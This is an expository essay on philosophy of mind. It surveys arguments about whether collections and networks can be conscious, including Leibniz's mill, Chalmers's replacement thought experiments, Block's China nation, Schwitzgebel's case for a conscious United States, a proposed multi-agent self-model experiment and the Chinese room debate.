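People often feel that Leibniz is right about the mill even when they can't state a convincing version of the argument. In *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, Barnett (2008) tries to explain this feeling, starting from a simpler case.

We can ask what it was like to be René Descartes as he wrote the *Meditations*, or Thomas Hobbes as he fled the English Civil War, but it seems absurd to ask what it was like to be the pair of them. If two people pinch their arms at the same moment, each feels a pain, but the pair does not feel a third pain. We can be sure of this without investigating any particular pair.

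Barnett looks for the source of our certainty that a pair of people is not conscious by changing one feature of the pair at a time. If the problem were that two people are too few, a larger group should seem a better candidate, but it is just as hard to believe that everyone on earth could be in agony while the collection of them was in bliss. If the problem were that the members are already conscious, a pair of unconscious things, such as carrots, should seem a better candidate, but it doesn't.

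Barnett considers whether a pair of people fails to be conscious only because the two are not related in the right way. He imagines shrinking Descartes and Hobbes, training them to do the work of the two halves of the mathematician Pierre de Fermat's brain, and putting them in his skull. When someone pinches Fermat's arm, they exchange signals and make his mouth say "Stop that!" Fermat himself might survive and feel the pinch, but it still seems absurd that the pair should feel it. Considering a structure instead of a mere collection doesn't help. The two philosophers could arrange themselves as a throne, which, unlike the pair, would cease to exist when they separated, but the throne doesn't seem conscious either.

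A defender of the brain will say that consciousness requires all of these features together, with billions of unconscious parts standing in the right relations and forming a structure. Barnett replies that a human body has all of them, and that it too stops seeming conscious when we attend to its parts. He imagines goggles that show a body at finer and finer resolution, until it looks like a galaxy of widely separated particles. Seen this way, the body seems to him no more likely than a galaxy to be a subject of experience.

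He concludes that we ordinarily conceive of a subject as something simple. We can still call a human body conscious because we mean that someone conscious occupies it. This is why we can imagine waking up in another person's body but can't make sense of a desk and a chair swapping bodies. We also tend to see a body as a single solid thing and forget that it has parts. On his account, the mill is persuasive because walking around inside a machine forces us to notice its parts.

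The goggles step is the weakest because it has to refute the combined explanation almost by itself. At that resolution, we would also struggle to see that the particles were digesting food, though bodies certainly do digest food. We might fail to see a subject because we have lost sight of how the particles are organised, not because we have noticed that the body has parts. Barnett could reply that digestion stops being puzzling once someone explains how the particles make up a stomach, while a similar explanation of the brain leaves us as puzzled as before. But that reply relies on the earlier claim about explanation, which needs its own defence.

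Even if the diagnosis is correct, it may tell us only about our concept of a subject. People once thought that solid objects had no gaps. When physicists found that tables are mostly empty space, people did not conclude that there were no tables. Barnett claims only that our ordinary conception requires subjects to be simple, and he leaves open whether there is strong evidence against it.

He traces several other famous intuitions to the same source, including the feeling that a swarm of bees, a nation of people imitating a brain, or Searle's Chinese room could not be conscious. He insists that we treat these cases consistently. If we have good evidence that a brain can be conscious despite having parts, then we have reason to distrust the intuition about simplicity, even when the parts are bees or citizens. Someone who thinks that brains are conscious and these other systems are not needs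 a reason that doesn't depend on the systems having parts.

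## Could the right organisation be enough, whatever the units are?

A functionalist will say that a brain is conscious and a swarm of bees is not because of how each is organised. No actual swarm is organised like a brain, but on this view, if one were, it would be conscious too.

One of the best-known arguments for this view comes from Chalmers, although he doubts that an account of a system's functions could ever explain experience. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a principle of organisational invariance: if a system is conscious, any other system with the same fine-grained organisation has experiences of exactly the same kind. ("Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.)

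We specify an organisation by saying how many components there are, what states each can be in, and how the next states and the outputs depend on the present states and any input. The table for the three-unit network is one such specification. A brain has an organisation at many levels. At a very coarse level, it is just two hemispheres affecting each other. Chalmers requires a level fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he usually takes neurons as the components. The two systems being compared must also be in corresponding states, since your twin doesn't share your waking experiences while asleep.

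### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of your brain, with a chip for every neuron, would feel nothing. Chalmers calls this copy Robot and asks what would happen if your brain gradually turned into it.

Surgeons first replace one neuron with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals, computes what the neuron would have done, and sends out the same signals. Then they replace its neighbour. The two chips can now communicate digitally, so the surgeons remove the converters between them. They carry on until no neurons are left. At every stage the components affect one another just as they did, so you behave just as you would have done.

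By hypothesis, you start with vivid experiences and end with none. If they vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron with a chip would eliminate a whole field of experience, and swapping the two back and forth would switch that experience on and off. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because in every fundamental law we know of, one quantity depends continuously on another.

The alternative is that your experiences fade. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the series, at a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he experiences only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise and his throbbing headache, but he hears only a distant rumble and feels only a slight twinge. He is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, yet he reasons as well as you do. Some blind patients make a mistake this large when they insist that they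 can see, but their judgment is damaged, unlike Joe's. Chalmers concludes that experiences probably wouldn't fade, and that Robot is therefore probably conscious.

Searle described a different outcome, in which you realise that you are going blind as the chips go in. You want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. In this version you are right about your experience but cannot control what you say. Chalmers replies that no part of the system could be feeling your horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when you were enjoying the game, and nobody thinks that the chips are having the new thoughts by themselves.

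This leaves open whether the silicon copy might see blue where you see red. A gradual shift from red to blue wouldn't make anyone badly mistaken, because people at the intermediate stages would still have vivid experiences with all the usual distinctions. Chalmers therefore changes the experiment for this case, dividing the replacement into ten stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. The surgeons build the circuit for that stage in silicon and install it in your head beside the original, with a switch between the two.

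Flipping the switch changes the colour you see. But the rest of your brain receives the same signals as before, so you don't flinch, pause or remark on it. If the switch is flipped back and forth, the colours will keep changing while you look straight at them and notice nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case. He keeps the circuit small because, if it were half the brain, someone could say that the switch created a new person, who would have no earlier colour to compare with the new one.

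He also points out that the molecules in your neurons change all the time. If experience depended on such details and not only on organisation, the colours you experience might be switching back and forth now without your noticing. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that people can notice large changes in their own experience, and anyone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that assumption.

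### Would you notice?

The argument doesn't require that anyone can build the chips. Mogensen observes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires. The principle would then have no silicon copies to apply to.

The argument depends on the claim that a rational, attentive person could not be badly wrong about her experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that the dancing colours are absurd. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same input after the switch, we should not be surprised if introspection misses the change, however real it is.

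Chalmers comes close to conceding this when he remarks that there is no point in doing the experiment, since we already know that the subject will report a constant red. We know this because the new circuit sends the same signals as the old one, so she would report a constant red whether or not the colour had changed. Her report is therefore no evidence either way. Joe's case is similar. Someone who doubts that Robot is conscious already thinks that a system can sincerely describe experiences it doesn't have, and needs a reason to trust Joe's descriptions more than Robot's. Chalmers's reason is that Joe is conscious and rational, whereas in Robot there might be nobody to be mistaken. This makes Joe's error strange, but it doesn't show what in Joe would prevent it.

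Mogensen resists the argument by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it has a holistic structure. If an experience belongs to a large pattern of activity rather than to individual neurons, the person might go from clearly conscious to borderline conscious as chips break up the pattern, without a long period of clearly having dim experiences. A borderline case is hard to imagine, and seeing pale pink is probably the wrong picture of it, because that is as definite an experience as seeing red.

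These replies make it easier to believe that silicon would feel nothing, but they don't show that it's true. The belief is still hard to accept in one respect, because almost everything we know about human experience comes from people's reports. A critic who allows that healthy people's reports may not match their experience has less evidence for any theory of experience.

Even if the argument succeeds, Chalmers thinks it shows only that, by a law of nature, a certain organisation always comes with a certain experience. It would not follow that the organisation grounds the experience, or that we could explain one by the other. He calls the result nonreductive functionalism, and a dualist could accept it.

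The argument also starts with someone we know to be conscious and concludes that copies of her are conscious too. It therefore can't show whether the three-unit network feels anything. The network makes no judgments about its experience, so if that experience faded, no judgment would be false.

The argument also does not identify which features of a brain's organisation matter. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat this as the main open question once we grant that experience depends on organisation. They distinguish five levels of description, and two systems that match at one level can differ at the next. The levels range from a system's outward behaviour, through its computations and internal causal structure, to its life as an organism and its interactions with its environment.

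### A nation in place of a brain

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) describes a system that has the organisation functionalists ask for but doesn't seem to have any experience. He begins with a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. Lights on the wall show what the sense organs are detecting, buttons control the muscles, and a card on a bulletin board shows the current state of the whole system. Together the men follow a table that describes you, and each man has one job. If the card shows G and light 17 comes on, a certain man presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

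Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, then about a billion. Each has a two-way radio, satellites display the card where everyone can see it, and an artificial body receives the commands. For one hour the nation does the work of your brain. The functionalism Block is attacking implies that the nation would have your mental states during that hour, including your pains. Block thinks there is good reason to doubt that it would feel like anything to be this system.

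The three-unit network shows what the people would be doing. Three people could play A, B and C, each holding up a card that shows 0 or 1 according to that unit's rule. If the cards show 101, for example, they show 111 next. Each person needs to see two cards and remember one rule, and doesn't need to know that there is a pattern.

Running the network the way Block's nation does would take eight people, one for each row of the table. When the board shows 101, the person responsible for that row changes it to 111, and the other seven do nothing. The board goes through the same states as it does with three people, each doing the work of one unit. But each of the eight responds to a state of the whole network, and none does the work of a single unit.

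This difference matters for Chalmers's argument, which replaces components one at a time and keeps the connections between them. The argument extends easily to a nation in which each person does the job of one neuron. It extends less easily to Block's nation, which follows the same overall table through quite different connections. A nation with one person per neuron would need about a hundred billion people. Block's would need far more if its table had to record the state of every neuron, since just thirty on-off units have more than a billion possible joint states. He assumes a coarser table of psychological states.

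So a functionalist who cares about fine-grained organisation could agree with Block about his nation and still think the larger one would be conscious. But most people find the larger one just as hard to believe in, and the usual replies apply to both.

One reply to Block is that a nation would be too slow to hold a conversation or play bridge. Block answers that we might meet intelligent beings who lived so slowly that we could follow their conversations only in time-lapse films, and that we wouldn't conclude they had no minds. If speed does matter, his argument requires only that little men who work fast enough are possible.

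Another objection is that a flood on the Yangtze could disrupt the nation but not you. Block replies that a bomb inside a computer would also stop it from running its program, but that wouldn't show that it wasn't running the program before. The nation gets its organisation from how it would respond to each possible input from the artificial body, and a flood is not one of those inputs.

The example of the three people with cards suggests a reply about scale. Nobody thinks the trio feels anything as a group, but most people don't think three relays do either, so the trio isn't a counterexample to functionalism. When we imagine the nation, we may just be picturing a larger trio and reaching the same verdict, even though the table is now far too large to picture. This gives us a reason to think our intuition about the nation might be wrong, but it doesn't show that it is.

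Chalmers replies more directly that it is just as hard to believe that a hundred billion neurons could produce experience, and yet they do, so what we find believable is a poor guide. Block had anticipated this. He agrees that a lump of grey matter seems no more suitable than a crowd of little men. But we know that we have brains and that we have experiences, so we can overrule our doubts about brains, and we know nothing like that about the nation. We can't argue from its behaviour, either. We infer that a wincing friend is in pain because pain best explains the wince, but the best explanation for a wince by the nation's artificial body is that someone designed the system to copy you.

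This is a good answer, but it shows only that we have evidence about brains and lack it about nations, not that the two differ in what they feel. The replacement argument is an attempt to supply the missing evidence. Chalmers notes that the same questions about fading would arise if the surgeons replaced your neurons with tiny people, or with people of normal size who work by radio. Block says that his case rests on there being no good independent reason to accept functionalism, and that someone could overturn his case by explaining away the apparent absurdity. Barnett suggests that we resist the idea of a conscious crowd because we conceive of a subject as simple, which would be one such explanation.

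### Minds made of minds

Perhaps the nation seems mindless because its parts have minds of their own. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism, addressed such cases by adding to his theory the condition that nothing that can feel pain divides into parts that each have the kind of organisation needed to feel pain. He wanted to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single subject of pain.

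Block shows that the rule is hard to state properly. If it forbids only systems made entirely of sentient parts, it doesn't exclude his nation, whose artificial body isn't sentient. If it forbids any sentient part at all, it implies that pregnant women can't feel pain. A better rule would forbid only sentient parts that play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

Block argues against this version with a story about a distant region where matter is infinitely divisible and some people are smaller than our electrons. They build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them to imitate those particles exactly, making large quantities of imitation carbon and oxygen. You settle there without knowing this. You eat the plants and breathe the air, and after a few years your body consists mostly of spaceships. The crews are sentient, and your neurons depend on their work.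 But your neurons function as they always did, and it is hard to believe that you gradually stopped feeling pain.

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, calls rules of this kind anti-nesting principles. He complains that Putnam gives no reason for his rule, apart from wanting to avoid the conclusion that swarms feel pain. Integrated information theory also rules out minds within minds, but it uses a general principle about which of several overlapping systems counts as conscious.

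An anti-nesting rule makes your consciousness depend on facts that you could never discover by introspection and that don't affect what you do. This is a serious objection for functionalists, who care about what parts do, not what they are like inside. Panpsychists should also be wary of the rule, because it would prevent units that have experience from forming a larger subject.

The spaceship case doesn't show that the nation is conscious. Block points out that the tiny pilots leave your psychology and nerve cells as they were, while his nation has neither a psychology nor nerve cells like yours. He suspects that our intuitions about the two cases differ for this reason, and that this is reasonable.

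### Is the United States conscious?

Block's imaginary nation exists only to copy a human being. Schwitzgebel argues that a real nation, the United States, should already count as conscious if materialism is true. He defines materialism as the view that we are conscious because the matter we are made of is organised in the right way. He means that the country has a stream of experience of its own, in addition to its citizens' experiences and any mood they share.

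He first imagines two species. The supersquids of Sirius have brains spread through a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light. They can detach their tentacles and send them hunting across the ocean without interrupting their thinking. The antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but instead of neurons they have ten million insects in their heads and humps, none of which knows who Shakespeare was. Both species evolved naturally, and both talk and write about their experiences. The argument then runs roughly as follows.

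1. It would be prejudice to deny that supersquids are conscious, so a conscious being can have parts that are far apart.
2. It would be prejudice to deny that antheads are conscious, so a conscious being can have parts that are themselves animals.
3. Rabbits are conscious, so a conscious being needn't be clever.
4. The United States processes information, pursues goals and monitors itself at least as well as a rabbit does.
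5. So a materialist should think that the United States is probably conscious.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Schwitzgebel first compares the number of connections in a brain with the number in the United States. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections. The comparison is loose, because millions of cells in an eye may be responding to a single printed page, whereas a neural connection links two specific neurons.

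Schwitzgebel agrees that transferring a lot of information isn't enough, since a huge download is presumably not conscious, so he turns to what the United States does. Its army goes around a mountain rather than crashing into it. The country watches for asteroids, counts its own members in a census, and tells other countries its position. When terrorists attacked New York, it responded at many levels. He asks whether a hamster shows more coordination than this.

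Chalmers's replacement argument applies to systems with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious being, so it doesn't cover the United States, which is not organised like a rabbit or anything else we know to be conscious. Schwitzgebel relies instead on a list of broad features that materialists cite to explain what is special about brains. Those features distinguish a brain from a bowl of chicken soup, but materialists may never have meant the list to be complete.

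It is hard to find a reason to deny that nations are conscious that wouldn't also rule out conscious aliens. Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness requires fast, synchronised activity, which brains have and nations lack. Schwitzgebel replies that we could meet planet-sized aliens whose thoughts took hours to cross their brains, and that we would have no good reason to deny them experience. Fred Dretske objected that a country's representations depend on the minds of others, as a column of mercury represents the temperature only because people use it as a thermometer. But the people who use a thermometer are outside it, while citizens are parts of their country, as the insects are parts of an anthead, an imagined alien with insects in place of neurons. Dennett raised the more practical objection that calling a nation conscious invites us to think of it as much more like a person than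 it is. Schwitzgebel thinks we can avoid this by not assuming that a nation's anger feels anything like ours.

Chalmers offered the most promising suggestion, without endorsing it. The United States may be capable of complicated things mainly because its citizens are, and only slightly because of how they interact. If two intelligent creatures sat in a mammoth's hump and steered it by talking to each other, the mammoth's cleverness would be theirs, and we would have little reason to attribute a further mind to it. In the same way, the country's position on Iran is subtle because some diplomats are subtle. What matters here is where the intelligence comes from, not whether the parts are conscious, so this is not an anti-nesting rule. It would also separate the United States from Block's nation, where each person's task is so simple that almost everything the system can do comes from the arrangement.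 A materialist could therefore reject a conscious United States and still accept a conscious nation of radio operators, which is the reverse of what most people would expect. However, the suggestion needs a way to measure how much of an ability comes from the parts, and neurons are not simple either.

Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, tries to give materialists a better principle, based on how a group's members are related to the group as a whole. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle may leave open that some actual groups are conscious, makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and looks ad hoc.

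*New Paper in Draft* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), which announced a draft of the argument, leaves four responses open: one could accept that the United States is conscious, reject materialism, find a good reason to accept materialism but not the consciousness of the United States, or become more sceptical of this whole way of doing metaphysics. One could also deny that rabbits or the aliens are conscious. The argument is most troubling for someone who is confident that the aliens are conscious, and that confidence comes largely from their conversation. The supersquids and antheads discuss their own experiences at length, whereas the United States issues statements about its economy and its wars but has never, as a country, discussed its own experiences.

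### A proposal to grow a self-model

If organisation is enough, we might be able to learn which organisation by building networks and watching what develops in them. Fitz (2025) proposes to do this in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*. The hypothesis, which Fitz attributes to the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach and his collaborators, is that a computing system made of any material could be conscious if it could perceive that it is perceiving (second-order perception). This resembles Leibniz's apperception, but Fitz looks for it in a collection of units rather than in a single one.

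The proposed world has two layers. The lower layer is a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, whose cells are each on or off. The upper layer is a population of agents, small neural networks that each observe one patch and predict what will happen there. In the simplest version, an agent gives a probability that its cell will be on at the next step, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. If it gave "on" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 if the cell is on and about 2.3 if it is off. The agents adjust themselves to keep their penalties low.

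Unlike Leibniz's monads, which do not interact, Fitz's agents can also send messages to their neighbours. The channels are too narrow for an agent to transmit its whole internal state, so each has to compress what it sends and interpret what it receives. Fitz expects this to lead the agents to model one another, settle on a common code, and eventually form a collective self-model, a representation of the whole population that no single agent contains. He thinks the channels must be narrow, because agents with perfect access to one another would not need to develop a language and would remain a mere aggregate.

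Fitz describes the paper as an introduction to a long-term research programme, and reports no simulations or results. He does propose measuring how far the parts depend on one another for information, how many of the agents' predictions are about other predictions, how long internal patterns persist, and how much changes in the agents' representations affect what the system does next.

The plan leaves some doubt about why a self-model should appear. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. An agent that can see all nine cells could learn the rule and predict perfectly without any messages. Fitz makes messages necessary by having the agents rely on them instead of direct observation. But then the eight neighbours could each send one bit, "on" or "off", and the agent could again predict perfectly. Only a tighter limit on messages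 or a harder task, such as predicting many steps ahead, would seem to give the agents any reason to represent one another, let alone the whole.

Fitz's measures also have a problem. He proposes to measure how well one agent understands another by the mutual information between the second agent's state and the first agent's reconstruction of it, which is how much can be learned about one from the other. If the first agent always reconstructs "off" when the second is on, and "on" when it is off, the mutual information is as high as it can be, even though the first agent is always wrong. Fitz also suggests that a system is more conscious when its network of shared understanding has fewer "holes", which are groups whose members understand one another in pairs but not all together. A single agent with no others to communicate with would get a perfect score on that measure alone, because it has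 no holes.

Better measures could probably solve these problems. Suppose someone runs the simulation and the agents form a stable representation of themselves as a whole that guides what they do. That would be interesting, because it would show that a system can come to represent itself without a designer building the representation in or any one unit being in charge. If Bach's hypothesis is true, it would also be evidence that the system is conscious. But the experiment would not test that part of the hypothesis, since someone who thinks self-models can exist without experience would predict the same measurements. The replacement argument couldn't settle this either, because the population of agents would not be a copy of anything we already know to be conscious.

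## Does the Chinese room argument work against a network?

If organisation is enough for a mind, it should not matter what is organised, and a man following a book of rules should do as well as a brain. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being that man and finds that he understands none of the conversation he is producing. This example, the Chinese room, has only one worker. The versions that matter most for networks came from the debate that followed, in which critics proposed systems with many parts and Searle imagined a gymnasium full of people.

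### The man in the room

Searle was thinking of a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger is burnt, we can tell that he didn't eat it, even if this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give such answers because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle uses "strong AI" for the view that a good enough program of this kind would literally understand the stories and also explain how people understand them.

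Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing and some rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and he follows the rules and passes other characters back. He doesn't know that the characters coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones going out are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, no better than he answers the Chinese ones, but he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. Since he does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, Searle concludes that the computer wouldn't understand the Chinese stories either.

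Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, states the argument in premises, which we can paraphrase as follows.

1. Programs are formal. They pick out symbols by shape and ignore what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Form does not constitute content and is not sufficient for it.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise, which Searle also defends directly. Suppose the man decides that the characters stand for chess moves, while someone looking in at the window takes them for stock market predictions. Nothing in the shuffling of symbols makes one interpretation correct and the others wrong.

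Searle concludes only that running the right program would not be enough to make a system think. He thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines. He also leaves open that something made of other materials could think if it had the brain's power to produce thought, just as something without chlorophyll might be able to photosynthesise.

### From understanding to experience

The Chinese room argument is about understanding, and more broadly about intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. A dog can't understand a story in Chinese but can presumably feel pain. So even if a network understands nothing, it might still have experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that understanding and consciousness might each exist without the other, since a program might also produce understanding without consciousness.

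Searle thinks understanding and consciousness are connected. Chalmers (1992) explains in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* that Searle counts a mental state as having content only if it is conscious or could become conscious. This implies that a system that can't be conscious can't understand. But we need the converse, that a system that doesn't understand can't be conscious, and that doesn't follow.

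We can apply the argument to experience by changing the example. Suppose the rules copy everything that goes on in a Chinese speaker with toothache, including the complaints. The man follows the rules but feels no toothache. The third premise then becomes the claim that form is not sufficient for experience. Most of the replies carry over, because we can still ask whether the room contains a second subject of experience, besides the man, who does have toothache.

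Searle would also deny that the units of a network perceive anything. He thinks people who say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature are speaking metaphorically and treating a tool as an extension of their own purposes. His view is compatible with perception in the thin sense, but it means that combining units that perceive in that sense isn't enough to make a network conscious.

### Could the whole room understand?

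The systems reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of characters.

Searle answers by having the man memorise everything, including the rules, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room to work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand it either.

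Searle also finds it absurd that adding some "bits of paper" could make a man who doesn't understand Chinese part of something that does. Critics writing in The New York Review of Books replied that this remark showed he had misunderstood the systems reply. The paper would matter only because it records the states that the program is working on, and it might have to record a great many of them. Chalmers notes that a single exchange could take the man months or years, and that our intuitions are not much help with a system that complicated.

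The virtual-mind reply claims that running the program could create a new subject that understands Chinese, and that this subject is neither the man nor the man together with his papers. One computer can run a chess program and a weather model at the same time, and what is true of one program need not be true of the other. Similarly, the man who has memorised the rules might support two minds. If we ask him in English whether he understands Chinese, he will answer no. If we ask in Chinese, the rules will presumably lead him to write the Chinese for "yes". We needn't believe the second answer, but the first doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from the English speaker.

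Searle considers a similar proposal, that the man contains one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replies that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that one squiggle comes after another. But this describes what the man knows about the characters, and the dispute is over whether the Chinese subsystem knows anything more.

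Searle makes the same complaint about his critics. He says that their only reason for believing in a second understander is that the answers are good, and his example was meant to show that good answers aren't enough. He is right that neither reply gives a reason to think that anything in the room understands Chinese. But the replies do show that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle the question. This is a problem for Searle because he claimed to have refuted strong AI, not just to have raised a doubt about it.

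He also argues that the systems reply would attribute minds to too many things. His stomach takes in and processes food, and at some level of description it is running a program, so by the same reasoning it would understand something. A functionalist will answer that it isn't running the right program. Searle thinks that someone could interpret the stomach's input and output as information about anything they liked, and in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he later argued that a system computes only relative to an observer's description of it.

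### Water pipes and a demon

Schank's program works with facts about restaurants, and its structure is nothing like a brain's. The brain-simulator reply concerns a hypothetical program that copies the firing of every nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. If we deny that this system understands the story, it seems we should also deny that the Chinese speaker does.

Searle answers with another example, in which the man operates a huge set of water pipes with one connection for every synapse (a junction between nerve cells) in the Chinese speaker's brain. When some characters arrive, he looks up which valves to open and close, and after he has turned them, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone suggests that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle has the man imagine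 the pipes and do all the work in his head.

Searle concludes that the simulation reproduces the brain's pattern of firing but not its power to cause understanding, much as a simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. That could be true, but his example of the pipes doesn't show what this power is or that the pipes lack it. He relies on our intuition that plumbing couldn't understand a story, so the doubts about our intuitions in the case of Block's nation apply here too.

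Chalmers's replacement argument can be extended to this case. In the extended version, tiny demons replace the neurons in the brain of someone who understands Chinese, each doing the job of one neuron. One demon then takes over his neighbour's job as well as his own. He doesn't need to send signals to himself, so he records the states of both neurons on slips of paper and uses each record to update the other. He takes over a third neuron, then a fourth, until he is alone in the skull with about a hundred billion slips, doing what Searle does in the room.

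A demon who took over the three-unit network would need only three slips. If they read 101, he applies the rules A = OR(B,C), B = AND(A,C) and C = XOR(A,B), and changes the slips to 111. He has to work out all three values before he changes any slip, because if he changed B first and used the new value to work out C, he would get 110. If he does this correctly, the slips go through the same states as three relays would, and each slip still affects the others, although only through him.

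Nobody expected any of the demons to understand Chinese, so the last demon's failure to understand it doesn't show that understanding has disappeared. If understanding did disappear along the way, Chalmers's questions about fading arise again, and so does the reply that the change might have gone unreported. The argument also applies only to programs that copy a brain in detail, which Schank's program does not. And one could object that the organisation does change when a single demon carries every influence from one slip to another, since the neurons acted on each other directly.

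### The luminous room and the Chinese gym

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They also doubt that programs of Schank's kind will ever produce a mind, but their reason is that these programs do badly at things brains do easily, such as recognising objects. They think Searle's argument doesn't support this conclusion, because his third premise, that form is never sufficient for content, already says almost the same thing. Someone who thinks the right program would produce understanding has no reason to grant that premise.

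They compare Searle to an imaginary critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that forces are not sufficient for brightness, and that electricity and magnetism are therefore not sufficient for light. To prove it, he has a man wave a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this should produce electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark.

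The man does produce electromagnetic waves, but he moves the magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so the waves are too long and too weak for anyone to see. We can't learn what light is from the dark room. Churchland and Churchland argue that we likewise can't learn whether rule-governed processes can amount to understanding from a man shuffling symbols by hand.

Searle says that the comparison with light fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that explain how light behaves, while formal symbols have none. A symbol, as a symbol, can only bring about the next step of the program when a machine is running it. If we appeal to the physical effects of the machine's circuits instead, the comparison becomes fair, but we are no longer defending strong AI, which holds that the physical details don't matter.

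A functionalist can reject this choice. When three relays follow the rules for A, B and C, one relay being on causes another to turn on. This pattern of causes is more than an abstract formula, since a printed copy of the rules lacks it, but it isn't specific to relays, since three people with cards could have it too. Searle accepts that a running program causes its own next step. The functionalist thinks this kind of causation is enough for a mind if the system is complex enough. Searle disagrees, and calling the symbols formal doesn't show who is right.

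The luminous room analogy is more convincing about understanding than about experience. Maxwell's theory succeeded by explaining what light does. If understanding is a matter of what a system can do, further research might explain it in a similar way. Anyone who agrees with Chalmers about experience will doubt that such research could explain experience, but that doubt doesn't come from the Chinese room argument.

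Churchland and Churchland are more hopeful about networks that work more like brains. In a simple example, each unit in one layer sends a signal to every unit in the next. The signal's strength depends on the sending unit's activity and the connection's weight, and each receiving unit adds up the signals it gets. Training adjusts the weights until the network turns each input pattern into the right output pattern. They say that such a network doesn't follow rules for manipulating symbols, so Searle's argument doesn't apply to it even if the argument is sound.

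Searle answers with the Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English. Each person does the job of a unit or a connection, and together they give correct answers to questions in Chinese. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland suggests that the people might hand one another green tokens for signals that tend to switch a unit on and red tokens for those that tend to switch it off. The number of tokens represents the weight of the connection, and during training the people change the lists that tell them how many to hand over. Nobody in the gym understands Chinese, and Searle says that the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean.

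He also argues that the gym adds nothing to the room. A single worker can compute, one step after another, anything that many units can compute at the same time. So if the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese by doing the computation, a network doesn't either.

Churchland and Churchland reply that it doesn't matter if nobody in the gym understands Chinese, because no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. They also point out that no gym would be big enough, since copying a human brain with one person for each neuron and another for each connection would take more than ten thousand times the population of the Earth. They think we should expect such a system to be able to think if someone did assemble it and modelled every pathway correctly, since it would be a large, slow and oddly made brain. Block would disagree, since he doubts that even a nation with the right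 organisation would have experiences.

Searle concedes that a big enough gym might have mental features that none of the people in it have, as a brain has features that its neurons lack, but he says this would have nothing to do with computation. So even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that a network's program wouldn't be what made it conscious, not that a network of people or relays couldn't be conscious.

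### Rules that apply below the level of meaning

Chalmers thinks networks can escape Searle's argument, but not for the reason Churchland and Churchland give. Searle's argument is about computation in general, and people usually run these networks as programs on ordinary computers. Chalmers finds a more important difference in how the parts that the rules apply to relate to the parts that are supposed to have meaning.

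In a traditional program, the symbols that the rules manipulate are also the symbols that represent things. A programmer might use the symbol ELEPHANT to represent elephants, but the symbol itself has no more to do with elephants than with apples. The program would run just as well if the programmer had written APPLE everywhere instead. The man in the room is in a similar position, because the characters he manipulates are the ones he is supposed to understand.

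In the networks that Chalmers has in mind, the rules apply to units and connections, and no single unit stands for anything. Instead, a pattern of activity across many units represents an elephant. The details of the pattern matter, because the network would stop working properly if we swapped the elephant pattern with the dog pattern. Similar things tend to have similar patterns, which helps the network respond sensibly to new examples. A person in the gym who doesn't know what her tokens mean may not be missing anything, because a single token doesn't mean anything.

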